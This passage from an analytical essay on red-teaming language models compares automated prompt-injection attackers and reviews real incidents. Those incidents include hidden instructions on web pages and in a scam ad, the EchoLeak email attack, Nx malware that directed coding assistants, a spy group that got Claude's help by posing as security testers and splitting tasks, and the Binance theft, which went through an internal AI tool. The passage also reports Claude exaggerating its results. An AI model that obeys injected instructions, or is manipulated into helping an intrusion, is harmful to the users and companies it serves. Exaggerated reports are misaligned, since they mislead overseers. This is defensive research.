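Suppose all six attacks in a group succeed, five with a known strategy (E = 1) and one with something fairly new (E = 0.25). Under the ordinary update, every advantage would be zero. PIPETTE calculates a separate advantage for the coverage reward, which is 2.24 for the new attack and −0.45 for each of the others. It gives coverage half the weight of success, so the new attack's combined advantage is 1.12. Training therefore still pushes the attacker towards new strategies when its old one works every time.

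PIPETTE found the most working attacks on both models (8,299 on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama-8B), and training on them gave the lowest hijack rate in all four rows of the table. He, Wang and colleagues also tested how well each attacker's strategies explained an unfamiliar kind of attack. On Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off near 0.20 for RL-Hammer and reached about 0.60 for PIPETTE. The hijack rates are more independent evidence than this comparison, which favours PIPETTE because it trained on the same kind of score, and which relies on a scoring model that nobody has checked against human judgement.

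Variety may be only part of the reason for those rates, because PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, and He, Wang and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the cause. Other work supports variety as an explanation. Damianakis and Psounis cite jailbreak research by Dabas and colleagues, in which models resisted unseen attacks better when the same number of training attacks covered more skills. They also report a result from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), where adding generated attacks that clustered on two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks against a model from 25.7 to 30.7 percent.

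The complete PIPETTE system adds a different way of training the defender, in which the model learns to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. Training rewards or penalizes individual words according to whether they fit the user's task or the injected one. The genetic search's hijack rate on the 40 tasks fell from 70 to 5 percent for Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5 to 10 percent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Both models completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before.

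A small language model generated those attacks, with about 250 attempts per task, so a stronger attacker would probably do better. He, Wang and colleagues also stopped after one round and did not test the hardened models against a newly trained attacker, a test that the repaired versions of KataGo failed.

### What a list of known attacks cannot count

AutoPI's 31 out of 34 is a share of the techniques that somebody has already described. Damianakis and Psounis derived the six classes from reasoning about models, but drew the smaller categories largely from published attacks. Their evidence that six classes are enough is that none of the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier classification schemes required a seventh, but those schemes also describe known attacks. A new class can be added only if it recurs in at least three independent public sources, so an unpublished attack can't change the count.

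The labelling rules make gaps in the list of techniques hard to notice. Every prompt injection contains an instruction, and an attack that fits no other class is labelled instruction manipulation. An attack that worked for an unfamiliar reason could therefore end up under "plain command", a technique that attackers had already covered. A separate label for successful attacks that the list doesn't explain would be more informative, because a rising share of them would be a sign that the list was going out of date.

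This way of counting puts optimized attacks at the greatest disadvantage. PIAtlas classifies a string from a gradient search by its appearance, usually as a "non-semantic sequence". Two such strings might exploit unrelated weaknesses in a model and still count as the same technique, while flattery and an appeal to urgency count separately because people have different names for them. A taxonomy in human terms therefore tends to make attackers that imitate people look more varied than attackers that search beyond human ideas.

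PIAtlas also leaves out where and how the text reaches the model. Damianakis and Psounis applied the list to 13 publicly disclosed prompt injections and found that the important trick in many of them was how the text was delivered, such as hiding it in a web page's code. AutoPI can't find such tricks because the benchmark fixes where its text goes. *ASPIRE* can vary the location, and in one test it succeeded by putting its instructions in the title of a Slack channel that contained no messages.

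If new attacks mostly recombine old techniques, an attacker could cover every technique and still miss the combination that breaks a well-defended model. AutoPI targets one sub-technique per attack, although the typical benchmark template already combines three techniques. AutoPI's 132 sub-techniques form 8,646 pairs and 374,660 sets of three, far too many to try in every scenario.

A dictionary like PIPETTE's can capture a strategy that isn't on any published list, because it is learned from the attacker's own successful attacks. But it can only compare new attacks with ones the attacker has already found, and there is no common scale for comparing two attackers with separate dictionaries. Neither a dictionary nor a published list shows how often real attackers use each technique, which is necessary for forecasting harm.

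## What real attackers of AI systems have done

Evidence about how often attackers use each technique comes mostly from searches of the web, AI companies' reports on misuse of their models, and the few victims who explain what happened. Most of the attacks on record are much simpler than those in research papers, although people who search for simple attacks will mainly find simple ones.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

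In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as variations on telling a model to forget its instructions. The phrases turned up 27,860 times in 1.2 billion pages, but many matches were tutorials or articles about prompt injection. After reviewing the matches, the researchers counted 12,075 real injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected machines.

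Few of the people who wrote these injections appear to be criminals. Site operators had put 81 percent of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites, and 2 percent came from visitors' comments and posts. In the full collection, about 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to detect AI visitors and 1,500 to manipulate a reputation. The most common template is a request for random numbers.

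How common a template is depends on whether one counts injections or hosts (roughly, websites). The random-number template makes up 23 percent of the injections and appears on 18 percent of the affected hosts. Another template, which asks the model to repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely, makes up only 7 percent of the injections but appears on half of the hosts. A red team imitating these records would have to decide whether to count an operator who copies one line onto 1,000 pages as one attacker or 1,000.

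By one measure, the collection looks nearly complete for injections that contain one of the search phrases. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections into 363 templates, 54 of which cover 95 percent of cases. At most 309 templates can therefore have occurred only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next such injection will follow a new template is about 2 percent at most. Many of the search phrases are commands to override the model's task, so it is not surprising that 99 percent of the injections try to do this directly. The search could easily have missed an optimized attack, such as one that imitates the model's private reasoning.

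The researchers also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarized pages containing injections. Smaller models that read the pages as plain text followed the injections up to 8 percent of the time. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent. An agent that read pages at random and followed 8 percent of injections would follow about one per 1.5 million pages, and the result would usually be a nuisance. But agents don't read pages at random, and a criminal can put an injection where a particular agent is likely to find it.

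Google also searched Common Crawl for prompt injections, in snapshots of two to three billion pages each. Its researchers looked for familiar phrases, used the language model Gemini to judge whether the text seemed out of place, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, helpful notes for AI summarizers, advertising, and attempts to keep AI agents out, including one that sent agents to a page that never finished loading. A few injections tried to steal data or delete files, but most of these looked like experiments or pranks. Google saw no significant use of the prompt injection methods for stealing data that security researchers had published in 2025.

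Malicious cases in Google's scans rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the rise is hard to interpret. An increase from 25 cases to 33, for example, would be 32 percent and could easily be due to chance.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes a more elaborate example. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, drew on the company's monitoring data and found a scam page for "military glasses" with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the page as an advertisement. The scammers used invisible text, several kinds of encoding and commands in several languages, and labelled the methods in the page's code. They seem to have worked through a list of known techniques, much as AutoPI does, but put them all on one page instead of testing them one at a time.

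Unit 42 identified 22 techniques across its cases. The attackers' aims included forcing purchases and donations, promoting a phishing site and deleting databases. Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wanted, so a hidden comment that tells an AI to delete its database counts as critical even if no AI would obey it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad-review system.

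*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, from Forcepoint, another security company, describes ten more injections on live sites, including attempts to commit financial fraud and to steal the keys that programs use to access online services. Forcepoint, too, found them by searching for familiar phrases.

### Email and software packages

Outsiders can't search private inboxes for attacks as they can the web, and the best-known email attack comes from researchers. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack in which a single email could make the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

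In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software package popular with programmers. The malware started AI coding assistants that were already on developers' computers and told them to search for files that might contain passwords or cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers already controlled the computers and could instruct the assistants directly, so this was not a prompt injection in the usual sense, where instructions are hidden in something the assistant reads.

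### What AI companies report about misuse

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on a group it believed was working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organizations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people made four to six important decisions in each campaign.

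To get Claude to cooperate, the group's operators pretended to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defences, and they divided the intrusion into small tasks that looked harmless individually. They relied overwhelmingly on freely available hacking tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and most of their own programming went into connecting these tools to Claude.

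A defender prepared for the usual techniques would therefore have recognized most of the individual actions, but might not have been ready for their speed, since the AI often made several requests per second. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes reported passwords that did not work. ARTEMIS similarly raised false alarms on the university network.

Other reports mostly describe familiar crimes carried out faster. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that the attackers it had caught were adding AI to old methods to save time, and were not gaining new abilities from its models. According to a Korean lawyer's column, *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (이, 2026), Google disclosed in September 2026 that an intruder in a cloud system had used AI to plan, build and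 carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours.

These reports cover only customers whose misuse a company noticed, so they leave out anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer. Outsiders also have trouble checking the reports. For example, Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign left out the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders would need to look for the same intruders.

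### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The FBI also holds the group responsible for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and nearly $300 million from KelpDAO in April 2026, according to *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), an article in The Record.

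Binance published its own account on November 3. The most detailed summary is by Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*:

1. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a tool for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the team.
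2. In September, a supposed project director contacted a second engineer through a genuine job platform. After a first interview with a fictitious HR representative, the engineer downloaded a test assignment onto his work computer, and it installed malware.
3. On October 20, the hackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more computers. One belonged to the engineer from June and the other to a colleague.
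4. On October 29, they logged on to the colleague's computer, used credentials stolen from the first engineer to install their own software, and ran a script that triggered the transfers.

After this long preparation, the hackers emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes before moving on to others, according to Constantin (2026) in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

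The sham interviews were predictable. *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance* (Stone, 2026) reports that the group usually gains access by posing as a recruiter and giving targets a coding test. Binance also says it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks earlier in the year. A red team imitating TraderTraitor would very probably have sent the engineers a fake job offer.

Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says that the novelty was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. He says of the other steps, "None of it required a model." 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes Changpeng Zhao, who founded Binance, as saying that AI is making hacking "so much easier". Zhao thought it very likely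 that the hackers had used AI tools, because they had broken into such a well-protected exchange, but he wrote this the day before Binance published its account.

Futurism put some of the blame on Binance's staff. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, writes that the first engineer downloaded the tampered software while trying to install an AI coding tool. But the June infection came from an ordinary malicious download, which could have happened with any program. Landymore also wonders whether the fake recruiter's personal photos and videos were AI-generated. AI may have made the recruiter more convincing, but criminals ran such scams long before it could produce realistic photos.

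Segal's view fits the published facts best, but hackers had used their victims' AI tools before. The Nx attackers did so more than a year before the Binance hack, which Segal calls the first large incident to raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. The Nx malware used the victim's coding assistant to search a computer the attackers already controlled, while the Binance hackers used the AI tool to reach other computers.

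It is unclear how they did this. They may have hidden instructions in something the tool would read, or they may have used permissions that the second engineer already had. The second method would be an old one, misusing a genuine account on a shared system, and new only in that the system was an AI. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that excessive permissions were at least part of the problem.

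### Would a test attacker have tried the same thing?

The table gives a judgement for each incident, not a test result, because nobody is known to have run either kind of attacker against these targets beforehand.

| Incident | Decisive step | Record-based attacker | Optimized attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web injections | Openly telling the model to drop its task | Yes | Only until it found something better |
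| Scam advertisement | Many disguised versions of one request | Yes, if its records included published demonstrations | Yes |
| Nx packages | Giving orders to the victim's AI assistant | Probably not | Yes, if the test included the assistant |
| Espionage campaign | Convincing Claude that the work was a security test | Yes | Yes |
| Binance, getting in | A fake job interview with a coding test | Yes | Probably not |
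| Binance, spreading | Using the internal AI tool | Not from this group's known methods | Yes, if the test included the tool |

The espionage campaign is the easiest case to anticipate. People had been persuading models to play a role since the first ChatGPT jailbreaks, and false claims of authority are among the techniques trained attackers use most. Either kind of attacker would probably have tried these techniques, and a developer who tested for them could have learned how well they worked.

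Each kind of attacker would probably have missed something at Binance. An optimized attacker needs many attempts and a clear result from each, whereas a fake interview takes weeks and may not produce a result until months later. The rules for tests on working networks also tend to forbid deceiving employees, as they did in the comparison between ARTEMIS and professional testers. An optimizer would therefore usually start from an already compromised computer.

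From the infected computer, an agent might well have found the AI tool, just as the agents in the experiment by Balassone and colleagues found the defender's monitoring tool. An internal AI tool with access to many computers gives an intruder much the same opportunity as a monitoring tool does. A red team could have combined the two approaches by following the group's records as far as the infected computer and then letting an agent search for a way to the wallets.

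The condition "if the test included the tool" matters in practice because a company that thinks of its AI assistant as an office program, rather than as part of the system that protects its money, may leave it out of the test. Using a better attacker in the test would not make up for that omission.

### Why the record is thin

As with network intrusions, the records include only attacks that somebody noticed. The Binance hackers destroyed their tools and traces as they went, and the company at first named one engineer's laptop as the source before finding further points of entry. Accounts of the second job interview still differ. Landymore writes that it took place over text, while Constantin mentions a video call with the supposed chief executive. A red team that wanted to copy the attack would need to know which is right, because only a video call requires an actor or a convincing fake.

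Researchers also search where evidence is easy to find. Google chose the public web partly for that reason, and the archive it searched leaves out most social media. Evidence of attacks through email, internal documents or chat conversations is in private logs, which contain customers' data and which companies have good reasons not to publish. Researchers may therefore learn more from the web searches about site owners who dislike AI visitors than about criminals who attack a particular company's agent.

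Few victims publish as much as Binance did, and Binance's loss of billions of dollars was already public. Its 57 earlier cases would show more of what the same attackers try, but press accounts of its report give only the total. Some attacks may be missing even from the victim's own records. Segal points out that an employee who suspects a fake interview has to admit to job hunting on a company computer to report it. He had no information that this had happened at Binance. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward.

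Records of attacks are also harder to interpret when attackers adopt published research. Many of the scam advertisement's tricks had already appeared in researchers' demonstrations, so a red team that copied the page would be reproducing researchers' ideas as well as criminals' habits. Once an optimized attack is public, criminals can copy it without doing any optimization themselves, as Go players did with the ring attack. A log of its later use would then look like evidence of what people try unaided.

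Repeated web scans could measure how quickly attackers adopt published techniques. By February 2026, Google had found almost no use of the 2025 data-theft methods, so criminals had not adopted them widely on the public web within the first few months to a year. Researchers could record when each technique was published and when it first appeared in a scan. Those dates would provide some of the evidence needed to set β, which represents how strongly real attackers respond to what works in the mixed objective from the opening section. Researchers would have to search for the new techniques specifically, because a list of old phrases would not find them.
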